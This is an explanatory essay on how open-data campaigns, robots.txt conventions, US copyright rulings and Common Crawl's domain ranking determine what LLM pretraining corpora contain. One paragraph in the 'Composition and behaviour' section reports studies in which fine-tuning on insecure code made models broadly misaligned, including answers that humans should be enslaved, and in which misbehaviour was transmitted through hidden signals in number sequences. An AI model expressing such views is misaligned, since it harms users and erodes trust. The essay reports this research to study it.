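# How open data policies and web crawl norms shaped what pretraining corpora teach models

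## How web text becomes training data

A pretraining corpus is the body of text from which a large language model first learns. Most of that text comes from the public web. Three groups that were not thinking about AI did much to shape what these corpora contain: campaigners for open access to research and culture, engineers who wrote conventions for web crawlers (programs that automatically visit pages and save copies), and Common Crawl, a small US nonprofit that has published free archives of web pages since 2008. Since 2023, website owners, courts and AI companies have been renegotiating the terms for using web text.

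During pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly whenever the prediction is poor. Tokens are the units in which developers count text. OpenAI estimates that one token is about three quarters of an English word, though the ratio differs in other languages. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, and reward outputs they want while penalising those they do not (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data for its model Olmo 3 7B, used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, a ratio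 of about 130 to one (*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026).

### Five decisions about one page

How much a web page, such as a local newspaper's report on a flood, is used to train a model depends on five decisions, made mostly by people who never deal with one another. The newspaper decides whether to publish the report openly or behind a subscription, and which crawlers may fetch it. The crawl's operator chooses which pages to visit from a much larger number of candidates. An AI developer then applies a quality filter, a rule or trained classifier that keeps some of the collected pages and drops the rest. Finally, the developer decides how heavily to weight the source.

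For a group of pages that together hold *N* tokens, the number of tokens a model reads in training is a product:

$$T = N \times o \times f \times s \times k \times r$$

- *o* is the share of the text that its owners publish openly, so that anyone can load it without paying or logging in.
- *f* is the share of this open text that crawlers may fetch.
- *s* is the share of the fetchable text that a crawl actually collects.
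- *k* is the share of the collected text that the filter keeps.
- *r* is the average number of times the model reads each kept token. It can be less than one, if the developer uses only part of the source, or more than one, if the developer repeats it.

Dividing *T* by the total number of tokens in training gives the group's mixture weight, the share of training that comes from it.

Suppose two groups of pages hold 10 billion tokens each (an invented figure) and differ only in how many of their owners allow crawlers.

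| | *N* | *o* | *f* | *s* | *k* | *r* | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.16 billion |
| Group B | 10 billion | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.72 billion |

The model trains on three times as much text from group A as from group B. The ratio would be the same if group B's owners allowed crawling as freely as group A's and the filter kept a tenth of group B's pages instead of three tenths. The corpus alone therefore cannot be used to determine whether the owners' crawling restrictions or the filter caused the imbalance.

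A developer who notices the gap can close it by raising *r* for group B from 2 to 6. Both groups then supply 2.16 billion tokens, but group B's are the same 360 million tokens repeated six times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from fresh text. No weight helps when an earlier factor is zero, as when no crawler may fetch the flood report, whatever its quality.

### Permission to copy and permission to fetch

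Open publication, in the sense of the factor *o*, means only that anyone can read the page. Copyright law determines whether they may also copy it. An open licence is a standing permission to copy and reuse a work, often on condition that the user credits the author. The Creative Commons licences are the best known. Works in the public domain are not covered by copyright, usually because their copyright has expired or because the law never protected them.

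Most web pages are under copyright, and their owners have granted no general permission to copy them, so a developer who does so needs some other legal ground. In the United States that ground is usually fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In the European Union, the text-and-data-mining exception in a 2019 directive lets anyone copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them. Owners can opt out, using machine-readable means for online works, but they cannot stop research organisations from copying under the exception for scientific research.

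Permission to fetch runs through a different channel, a small text file called robots.txt at the top level of a website. The convention dates from 1994, and Koster (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, sets out its current form. A complete file can be three lines long:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

The first line names the crawler that the rules apply to, which here is Common Crawl's CCBot. In the second line, the site's owner asks CCBot not to fetch any address that begins with /archive/. The third line makes an exception for one folder, which works because a crawler must follow the rule with the longest matching path when two rules conflict. CCBot may fetch the rest of the site, since no rule mentions it. Other crawlers may fetch everything, because the file contains no rules for them and no catch-all group, which an owner would write with an asterisk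 in place of a name.

So the default is permission, but it is less clear whether it is also consent. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), who audited 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis*, decline to say that an owner who wrote no restriction agreed to anything.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Koster writes that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", so an owner who needs a real barrier has to use something like a password. Longpre and colleagues note that the major search engines respect robots.txt even though it is not legally enforceable. The file can specify which crawlers may visit which paths, but not how they may use the content. An owner who welcomes search engines but objects to AI training has to find and list each company's training crawler by name. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, a draft standard by Illyes and Thomson (2026),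 would let owners state preferences about AI use in the same file.

A site's new crawling rule applies only to future visits and doesn't remove copies that a crawler has already saved. Longpre and colleagues found that 5 to 7% of the tokens in three widely used corpora came from sites that had fully barred at least one AI-related crawler by April 2024, but the text was still in the corpora.

### From crawl to training mix

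No crawl collects everything the first two decisions leave open. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack interviewed Common Crawl's staff, who stress that their archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. A few large companies run their own crawlers, but most developers who disclose their sources use Common Crawl.

Crawled data is full of menus, spam, error messages and repeated copies. According to Baack, developers usually clean it by keeping one language, dropping pages that contain certain words or break simple rules of form, scoring the rest with a classifier trained on text they consider good, and deleting duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model, describes a pipeline that starts with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl's archives. Rules about length, symbols, repetition, spam and language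 reduce them to 38.8 billion, and deduplication leaves 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. The loss of distinct text is smaller than this figure suggests, because a crawler that returns to the same page every few months produces a new document each time.

How much web text survives filtering depends heavily on the rules a developer chooses. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of rules at one step of its pipeline, using 39.1 billion English documents. The traditional set kept 32.6% of the documents and the revised set kept 87.3%. One traditional rule drops pages with too low a proportion of alphabetic text. It is meant to remove garbled pages, but it also removes pages full of formulas. The team lowered that threshold from 0.8 to 0.26, removed five other rules, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip the step.

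Li and colleagues take the gap as proof that traditional rules throw away too much useful text. They are probably right about technical pages, but their next filter, a model that scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety, rejected about a third of what the looser rules had let through. Either way, the factor *k* for the flood report depends on the developer's choices as well as on the report itself.

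The last decision, weighting, can greatly change a source's share. *Olmo 3* reports how much text was available from each source and how much went into the pretraining mix. Dividing the second amount by the first gives *r*, the average number of times the source's text appears in the mix.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
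| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

Mathematical web pages make up under 0.4% of the available text but 2.6% of the mix. The developers arrived at such proportions by training many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different blend of sources and topics, and measuring how well each one predicted correct answers to test questions. They used the results to estimate which blend would do best, with a limit of roughly four to seven repetitions for any one source. The tests cover subjects such as mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the chosen blend of web text strongly favours science and software. Topics that do little for the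 test scores, such as local news, lose share to topics that do more, without anyone having to decide that they deserve less room.

The averages don't show a further selection within each topic, where the developers sort web pages into twenty tiers by quality score, repeat pages from the best tiers and leave out the worst. At most a third of the available web documents made it into the mix. Filtering and weighting can therefore overlap in practice, since a page that passes every filter may still have an *r* of zero.

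Other developers don't reweight their sources. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a smaller model whose training text is about 80% web data, with each source's share proportional to its size on disk. Training passes over each source 0.89 times, so the fifth decision doesn't change their relative shares. The web text comes from two corpora that other teams had filtered, so those filters had already set the shares.

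### Composition and behaviour

The formula gives exposure, the amount of a group's text that a model is trained on, but most arguments about corpora are about the model's behaviour. A model's values are the priorities its answers show when considerations such as privacy and public safety conflict, whether or not the model has inner experience. Bias is a systematic tilt in its outputs for or against a group, country or viewpoint, relative to a stated baseline. Controllability is how reliably developers can set, remove and check a model's knowledge and behaviour. A complete inventory of the corpus would not be enough to establish any of these, partly because post-training can change them.

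Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven base models and their post-trained versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. A score of zero is neutral, and +3 means odds of about 20 to one for the favoured country. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 on favouring China, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, although Bladon and Bent say it was trained primarily on Chinese-language text. The post-trained version scored +2.91. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, and in six of the seven families post-training moved the model in the direction expected from its maker's country or region. But Qwen was the only post-trained model that clearly favoured China, and Bladon and Bent concede that base models may have leanings that a forced choice between two answers does not reveal.

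Other studies suggest that the corpus plays a larger role. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the political stance of Olmo 3's training documents with the stance of the model's answers. The correlation is 0.91 for the base model and rises only to 0.96 after the first step of post-training. The study covers only one model family, and the correlation does not show that the documents caused the answers. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examines stereotypes about gender, profession and race in three model families. It finds that post-training largely preserves the internal representations from pretraining, with modest changes in how strongly the stereotypes show. The training stage that matters may well differ by type of bias.

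Post-training also varies in ways unrelated to data. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) used different algorithms to train models on the same set of human-style preferences, and the resulting models expressed different values.

An inventory can also miss what a text teaches. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained finished models further on code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, and some answers claimed that humans should be enslaved. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. A count by subject would label both datasets "insecure code". *Language models transmit behavioural traits through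 hidden signals in data* reports that a model can pick up misbehaviour from number sequences that a misbehaving model wrote, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. These experiments used small amounts of text late in training, and pretraining on trillions of mixed tokens may dilute such effects.

To isolate the effect of a corpus, an experiment must change only the text. Li and colleagues tested capability this way by training models of identical design, with three billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora, all drawn wholly or largely from Common Crawl. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects where guessing earns 25%. Scores ranged from 28.0% for FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that selects pages for educational value, to 47.2% for the team's own CuraWeb. Averages across ten tests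 were much closer, at 44.3% and 48.1%.

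## 1994 to 2016: crawling norms and the open-content campaigns

Most of the rules about which text crawlers could reach were in place before anyone trained a large language model. Crawler operators and US courts established that a crawler may fetch a page unless the page's owner objects. Campaigners for open research, software, culture and government data persuaded writers and institutions to publish freely, though far more for some kinds of writing than for others.

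### How permission became the default

In 1993 and 1994 web robots were a nuisance to people who ran servers. Some swamped a site with rapid requests, some fetched the same files repeatedly, and some triggered scripts that cast votes. Martijn Koster, an engineer at the British software firm Nexor, proposed robots.txt in response. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) sets out the version that most robot authors on a mailing list had agreed to by 30 June 1994. In his announcement three days later, also titled *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, Koster (1994) reported that most robots in operation already used the file or would soon.

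The standard's simplicity helped its adoption. Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, explains that the design ruled out special network protocols and any change to existing servers or clients, so an administrator only had to save a file. Under the 1994 text, robots were to "consider themselves welcome" if the file was missing or empty. The opposite default would have kept robots off every site whose administrator had never heard of the convention, which would probably have severely limited the early search engines.

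The 1994 text deals with overloaded servers and unsuitable pages, not with later uses of the copies. It mentions one drawback, that only the server's administrator can edit the file, not the people whose documents are on the server. On a site like Wikipedia or GitHub, one organisation therefore sets the crawling rules for millions of contributors.

Search engines soon gave owners a reason to leave the default alone, because they sent readers to the sites whose pages they copied. Pierce (2024), in *The text file that runs the internet*, calls robots.txt a "handshake deal" among the web's pioneers. The exchange lasted because a search engine's product was a list of links, even though nothing in the file required search engines to send readers to the sites.

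### What the courts protected

US judges gave this practice legal backing. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that an image search engine could copy a photographer's pictures and show them as thumbnails. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corp*, explains that the court allowed this because the thumbnails helped people find images, whereas the originals were art, and because the small copies did not harm the photographer's market.

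In *Blake A. Field v. Google, Inc.* (2006), the District of Nevada considered whether a site owner's silence could count as permission to copy. Field, a lawyer, wrote 51 short works in three days, put them on his own website, and demanded $2.55 million from Google for offering users stored copies of the pages. He knew that a tag in the page's code would have prevented this, but chose to leave it out. The court treated that choice as an implied licence. It also found fair use, and accepted that Google could not contact every site owner to ask.

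The decision is narrower than the practice it came to support. The court wrote that silence counts as consent where the copyright holder knows of the use and encourages it. Field knew exactly how Google would use his pages, unlike a blogger in 2006 whose posts ended up in a training corpus. He also objected only to the copies that users later retrieved, not to the crawler's first copy. When another court followed the ruling in 2008, the law firm Proskauer, in *Parker v. Search Engines Part II* (2008), described Field as an author who had failed to deploy a robots.txt file, although he had written one that allowed every robot to crawl his site.

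Google's book scanning raised a harder problem, because authors had not put those works online. From 2004 Google scanned more than 20 million books from research libraries without asking the copyright holders. Anyone could search the full text, but a search showed at most three snippets of about an eighth of a page each, and Google permanently withheld one page in ten. The Second Circuit held in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015) that this was fair use. The judges reasoned that copying whole books to make them searchable served a new purpose and gave the public no substantial substitute for the books. They also wrote approvingly of the research the scans made possible, such as tracking how often a phrase appears over centuries. The Supreme Court declined to hear the authors' appeal in April 2016.

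AI developers later relied on this ruling, since they too copy entire works for a purpose other than reading. But the ruling depended partly on how little of each book the public could see, and a model that writes new text is a different product from a search tool. The ruling also did not release any books. Google's contract with the University of Michigan required the library to keep crawlers away from its scans, for example by using robots.txt.

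### The campaigns for open text

The campaign to share software openly began early, in 1983, when Richard Stallman started the GNU project so that people could run, study, change and share programs. Its General Public License requires anyone who distributes a modified program to release the source code on the same terms. Other open-source licences, such as MIT's, require little more than keeping the copyright notice. GitHub, a hosting site that opened in 2008, gathered much of this code in one place, alongside public code that has no licence.

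The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 so that researchers everywhere could get new papers at the same time, without waiting for a journal. Anyone may read the papers, but most authors grant arXiv only the right to distribute them, rather than releasing them under an open licence.

The campaign for open access to research got its definition from a meeting that George Soros's Open Society Institute called in Budapest. The Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration*, dated 14 February 2002, calls for removing price barriers to journal articles to speed up research and share learning between rich and poor. Under its definition, anyone may copy and share the articles, index them with a crawler, "pass them as data to software" and put them to any other legal use. The one condition is that authors keep control over the integrity of their work and receive proper credit.

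In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), the Budapest Open Access Initiative calls for open access only to work that authors already give away without expecting payment. That covers journal articles and preprints, and could extend to theses, government reports and judicial opinions. It leaves out novels, news, textbooks and most scholarly books.

PubMed Central, the US National Institutes of Health's free archive of biomedical articles, grew through both voluntary and mandatory deposits. Since 2008, researchers funded by the agency have had to deposit their papers there so that the public can read the research it paid for. Only some of those papers carry an open licence.

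Creative Commons, founded in 2001, took the idea beyond research. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, and his co-founders wanted there to be more works that others could build on. They released their first licences in 2002. All six of today's standard licences require credit. An author can also forbid commercial use or adaptations, or require adaptations to carry the same licence (known as share-alike).

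Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched Wikipedia in 2001 as an encyclopaedia that anyone could edit and copy. It first used a GNU licence written for software manuals, then moved in 2009 to a Creative Commons licence that requires people who reuse the text to give credit and share any adaptations under the same terms. Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky chose the same kind of licence in 2008 for Stack Overflow, their free question-and-answer site for programmers. It grew into the Stack Exchange network, which regularly published copies of all its posts for anyone to analyse.

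Copyright does not cover US court opinions or the federal government's own writing, so the obstacle to using government text was access more than copyright. The Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, collects court opinions and publishes them in bulk. Its aim is to provide "free, public, and permanent access to primary legal materials" (quoted in Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022, *Datasheet for the Pile*). The US patent office released its files to help research on innovation and support a White House policy of opening government data.

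In almost all of these cases, the writers were volunteers, like Wikipedia's editors, or already drew salaries, like judges and most researchers. Reporters and novelists mostly make their living by selling their text, and no campaign of similar size asked them to give it away.

### Half of an early corpus

The effect is easy to see in The Pile, a corpus of 22 sources that the open research group EleutherAI assembled for training language models. The paper *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports each source's size in gibibytes (GiB), how often training passes over it, and the resulting mixture weight. One GiB holds roughly a billion characters of English.

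| Source | Text | Size (GiB) | Passes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | Biomedical articles | 90.3 | 2 | 14.4% |
| arXiv | Research papers | 56.2 | 2 | 9.0% |
| GitHub | Program code | 95.2 | 1 | 7.6% |
| Free Law Project | US court opinions | 51.2 | 1.5 | 6.1% |
| Stack Exchange | Questions and answers | 32.2 | 2 | 5.1% |
| US patent office | Background sections of patents | 22.9 | 2 | 3.7% |
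| PubMed | Biomedical abstracts | 19.3 | 2 | 3.1% |
| Wikipedia | English articles | 6.4 | 3 | 1.5% |
| EuroParl | European Parliament proceedings | 4.6 | 2 | 0.7% |
| PhilPapers | Open-access philosophy | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NIH ExPORTER | Summaries of research grants | 1.9 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Common Crawl | Filtered web pages | 227.1 | 1 | 18.1% |
| Ten other sources | Books, linked web pages, subtitles, chat and others | 215.7 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 30.0% |

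The eleven sources above Common Crawl hold 46% of the text but get 52% of the weight, because the developers repeated text they considered high-quality. Common Crawl holds 28% of the text and gets 18% of the weight. The three biomedical sources together get almost as much weight as all the filtered Common Crawl pages. Books3, a collection copied from a private file-sharing site, gets another 12% of the weight.

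Even after three passes, Wikipedia has only a quarter of the weight of US court opinions, because an encyclopaedia is short compared with a century of case law. But Wikipedia also influenced which web pages went into another corpus, CC-100. According to Gao and colleagues, CC-100's makers trained a small model on Wikipedia and used it to discard pages that resembled Wikipedia too little or too much.

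To test the effect of the mix, Gao and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models of identical design on equal samples of about 40 gigabytes from The Pile, raw Common Crawl and CC-100. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, where lower is better.

| Test text | Trained on The Pile | Trained on raw Common Crawl |
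|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| PubMed Central | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Court opinions | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Common Crawl pages | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Some of that advantage arises because the test text comes from the same sources as The Pile's training text. On LAMBADA, where a model must guess the last word of a passage from a novel, the two models scored nearly the same, with 50.1% for the Pile model and 49.7% for the CC-100 model. So the open sources improved the model's skill with specialist writing, with no visible loss elsewhere. Gao and colleagues also sorted the text by topic and found that programming, logic, physics and law were largely absent from the Common Crawl portion.

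The Pile is an extreme case. About 76% of the pretraining text for Olmo 3, the recent model whose mix appears above, came from Common Crawl and well under 0.1% from Wikipedia, although academic PDFs and code made up a fifth. Encyclopaedias and court opinions don't contain enough text for a developer who needs trillions of tokens.

### Who wrote it

The Pile's open half comes from a narrow group of people. The court opinions are by American judges, and the grant summaries describe research funded by one US agency. The arXiv papers are mostly in mathematics, computer science and physics. Gao and colleagues estimate that 97.4% of the corpus is in English, which they say 13% of the world's population speaks, though their language detection is unreliable for rare languages. The register is also formal. Most components contain a smaller share of profane words than the Common Crawl portion does,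 according to a crude automatic count that would flag the German article "die" as profane.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors are also not representative of the public. A 2008 survey by the Wikimedia Foundation and UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht, found that about 13% of editors were women. Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw later corrected for differences in who chose to respond and raised the estimate to 16%. These figures count editors, so they do not show how much of Wikipedia's text women wrote. They also do not show what a model learns from that text, because the gender balance of a group of editors does not determine how fairly it writes about women.

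### A bargain kept or broken

Gao and colleagues also recorded whether each source's authors had consented. They count consent as given if the authors agreed to the use, or if no reasonable person in their position could have assumed that their text would not be used for purposes such as research. Twelve of the 22 sources, with about 46% of the weight, meet this standard. They include ten of the eleven open sources in the table, all but GitHub. This standard treats a decision to share openly as agreement to AI training, which people now dispute. Creative Commons itself, in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026), asks whether the intentions behind sharing before AI still hold.

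*Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026), a joint statement by Creative Commons and the US policy group Public Knowledge, argues that AI companies broke a deal. Creators and publishers supplied the open web with content, and platforms gave them acknowledgement and traffic in return. In this view, AI companies take the content but send back far fewer visitors. They also lock up valuable data through exclusive contracts, which the statement calls extractive enclosure. Publishers respond with blocks, licences and lawsuits, which it calls defensive enclosure. Macpherson and Tumadóttir fear that the outcome will suit large developers and large rights holders and shut out everybody else.

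Downes (2026), in a commentary on *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, argues that there was never a bargain. He thinks most people online are just talking to each other, and that restricting access to one's text is a natural response only for those whose business model always involved such restrictions. He expects a new bargain to favour institutions and burden everyone else with legalese.

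Downes is right about the documents, since the 1994 robots.txt text doesn't promise visitors and the Budapest declaration asks for credit, not traffic. But people can rely on an unwritten practice, and newspapers that depended on advertising did rely on search engines to bring them readers. The complaint fits those newspapers much better than it fits most of the sources in The Pile's open half. Judges, for example, don't write opinions to attract web traffic. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange fall somewhere in between, because they are free to read but recruit contributors from their visitors.

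The Budapest wording on open-access articles favours the developers. Its signatories can hardly have imagined chatbots, but passing articles to software as data is a fair description of pretraining. The developers' position is weakest on credit, because a model that restates a finding often leaves out who found it. Copyright protects an author's expression and not the finding itself, so the omission may violate scholarly custom without breaching a licence.

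Stricter licences would not change much. A licence's conditions bind only people who need the licence, and a developer does not need one if the copying is fair use or falls under the EU's text-and-data-mining exception. This helps explain why Hollich (2026), in the Creative Commons presentation *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, advises choosing the most permissive licence that meets your goals, because restrictive ones hamper human reusers and do little to prevent AI use.

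Others defend free crawling as a good in itself. Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, points out in a June 2026 article carried in Techdirt's *Scraping stories* that journalists crawl sites to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive does it to preserve pages that would otherwise vanish, and shoppers benefit from tools that compare prices. Noble grants that AI bots can overload websites and that publishers have reason to worry about lost income. But she objects to new technical standards that would let site owners block any crawler they dislike or charge it for access, because researchers, archivists and startups could not pay, while the largest AI companies could. Macpherson and Tumadóttir fear a similar outcome, so the two camps disagree less about the danger than about whether new obligations on AI companies would reduce or worsen it.

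Some open-knowledge campaigners now want contributors to be able to limit how others use their work. The Sharing Shift, a project involving the Open Knowledge Foundation, is developing licences and other rules to make such limits enforceable. A licence that barred AI training would fail the Budapest definition, which allows any lawful use.

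## From 2007: which pages Common Crawl collects

By 2007 almost anyone was free to run a web crawler, but only the big search companies could afford to run one on a large scale, and they did not share their collections. Gil Elbaz, who left Google that year, founded Common Crawl to give researchers and small firms a similar collection for free.

Elbaz had joined Google in 2003, when it bought Applied Semantics, the advertising-software company he had co-founded. In a later interview that Baack quotes, he said he had worried that the amount of data Google held would make it a "monopoly of innovation". In response, he started Factual, a company that sold cleaned and structured data about places to customers such as Microsoft, and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away web pages mostly as it finds them and leaves the cleaning to its users.

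Common Crawl has always been a small organisation, but AI developers came to depend on it. It had one employee around 2020, when OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3, and now lists about 18. Its main funder is Elbaz's family foundation. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had been trained on filtered versions of the archive.

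### Why Common Crawl declines to curate

Common Crawl deliberately leaves its pages uncleaned. Its director told Baack in 2023 that a researcher measuring hate speech in a country needs that speech in the data. Removing it would help some users and hurt others, so each user should classify the content for their own purpose.

In 2011 Common Crawl hesitated to remove spam, because people who build spam filters need examples. It later relented because some spam sites link to one another so densely that a crawler can get stuck among them. In October 2017 one such cluster supplied 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl, according to *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides by the organisation's main crawl engineer. The crawler now limits how many subdomains it visits on each domain, and staff intervene manually when it gets stuck.

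Common Crawl doesn't judge pages, but it still has to choose among them because it can't fetch them all. Nagel calculates that an average crawl of 3 billion pages contains links to more than 25 billion different addresses. Common Crawl's influence on training corpora therefore comes mostly from how it chooses which pages to fetch.

### From donated lists to a ranking of domains

From 2008 to 2012, Common Crawl ran a custom crawler and ranked pages with PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine. It released only three datasets in that time. Then blekko, a search-engine startup, donated its rankings and metadata for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages. Common Crawl's staff no longer had to work out which pages to crawl next, so they could aim for monthly releases. Blekko's view of which sites were worth visiting also shaped the crawls that used its data.

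IBM bought blekko in 2015, and the lists of addresses donated later, which had up to 400 million entries, were too short to fill a crawl. Nagel, who joined Common Crawl in 2016, had to find good addresses automatically. Following every link brings in a lot of junk. He drew on the work of Common Search, a nonprofit search-engine project, and since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a domain can be reached through links from the rest of the web.

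The harmonic centrality of a domain *x* is

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where *d(y,x)* is the smallest number of links that lead from domain *y* to domain *x*. A domain that links directly to *x* adds 1 to the score. A domain two steps away adds 1/2, a domain three steps away adds 1/3, and a domain with no path to *x* adds nothing.

Suppose three domains link directly to domain A, and four others can reach A in two steps. A scores 3 × 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 5. Four domains link directly to domain B, and no others can reach it, so B scores 4 and ranks below A even though more domains link to it directly.

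A domain's PageRank, by contrast, depends on the PageRank of the domains that link to it, and each linking domain divides its influence equally among all the domains it links to. Suppose that each of the three domains linking directly to A also links to nine unrelated domains, while every other domain in the example has a single outgoing link. A now receives only a tenth of the influence of each domain that links to it. With the usual settings, B's PageRank is almost three times A's. A's harmonic centrality is still 5, because the extra links don't change any domain's distance to A.

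The two measures can also rank domains differently on the real web. In Nagel's list of US university domains, Brigham Young ranks 394th among all domains by harmonic centrality, ahead of Carnegie Mellon at 438th. By PageRank, it ranks 2,736th, well behind Carnegie Mellon at 593rd.

Common Crawl's staff prefer harmonic centrality because they find it more robust against link spam, and rough arithmetic suggests why. The link graph that Common Crawl released in August 2026 covers 119.7 million domains. A site that half of them can reach in four steps scores about 15 million. If a spammer points 70,000 domains at that site, its score rises by at most 70,000 points, or less than half a percent.

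The same arithmetic means that a single link from a hub can raise a site's score a great deal. If Wikipedia links to a small site, every domain that can reach Wikipedia in three steps can reach the small site in four. So a site's score depends heavily on who links to it, even though the formula gives all domains equal weight. A community's websites will score poorly if they link mainly to one another, however many links they exchange.

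### How a monthly crawl is filled

Common Crawl keeps its known addresses in an internal database called CrawlDB, which held about 25 billion of them in August 2023. For each address it records a score, the date of the last attempt to fetch the page, and whether the attempt succeeded. Nagel's slides and Baack's interviews describe how a crawl worked in 2022 and 2023:

1. Staff add new addresses. About 4 billion come from links in the previous crawl and another 4 billion from sitemaps, which are lists that websites publish of their own pages. A quick one-day crawl that starts from 40 million home pages supplies 1.5 billion more.
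2. The software gives each domain a budget that depends on its centrality rank. A top domain can supply up to 35 million addresses, but no more than 150,000 from any one host (en.wikipedia.org and fr.wikipedia.org are two hosts on one domain). A domain ranked below 64 million can supply 1,000.
3. Each page inherits a score from its domain. The software raises the score if CCBot has never fetched the page or has not done so for a long time, and lowers it if the last visit was recent.
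4. The software selects the highest-scoring addresses that fit the budgets until it reaches the monthly quota. There is no fixed pass mark, so a score that gets a page in one month may not be enough the next.
5. CCBot works through the list in about two weeks, waiting at least five seconds between requests to the same host. From 4 billion listed addresses it gets about 3 billion pages. The rest fail because of errors, network faults or robots.txt rules.

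Common Crawl's main crawl can miss a local newspaper's flood report for several reasons. CCBot may never find a link to it. If few well-connected sites link to the newspaper, the crawl allots it only a small number of pages, and the report may not be among them. If the newspaper takes the report down after a week, it may appear and disappear between two crawls. Common Crawl has run a separate, continuous crawl of news sites since 2016, but only one of the 47 models in Baack's review used it.

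Common Crawl's copies of large sites are incomplete too. Under the 2022 limits, a single crawl could hold at most 150,000 pages from English Wikipedia, which had more than six million articles. A developer who wants the whole encyclopaedia has to get it from Wikipedia directly.

The quota is partly financial and partly a choice. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach further down the ranking and bring in more junk, which users would have to filter out.

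### What a crawl leaves out

In 2023 Nagel estimated that about half of the addresses in each month's crawl had appeared in an earlier one. The share now seems to be higher. The table uses figures from Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The last column comes from subtraction.

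| Crawl | Pages | Registered domains | New addresses | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2.1 billion | 37.1 million | 626 million | about 70% |
| June 2026 | 2.10 billion | 33.6 million | 479 million | about 77% |
| August 2026 | 2.14 billion | 33.1 million | 0.7 billion | about 67% |

The crawls have also become smaller. The October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages (371 tebibytes of uncompressed content), down from 2.61 billion pages (468 tebibytes) a year earlier.

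Common Crawl finds very little exact overlap in content between monthly crawls, so repeat visits do pick up changes, although a new date or advertisement is enough to make an old page count as different. One month's crawl also contains less of a site than the whole archive does. Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, explains that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). A developer who uses a single month, as Google did in 2019 for the corpus C4, will miss stable pages that several years of crawls would include.

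Some domains appear every time while others come and go. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, looked at crawls from 2020 to 2025. If all domains had the same chance of inclusion, two statistics would imply the same rate of coverage: how much of one crawl reappears in later crawls, and how fast the total number of distinct domains grows. They did not. The data fit better if the web consists of a core that every crawl includes and a changing shell that each crawl samples only in part. If the core makes up a share *κ* of the web and a crawl reaches a share *c* of the shell, the core's share of the crawl is

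$$\mu = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + (1-\kappa)\,c}$$

With invented values of 10% for *κ* and 20% for *c*, the core is a tenth of the web but 36% of the crawl.

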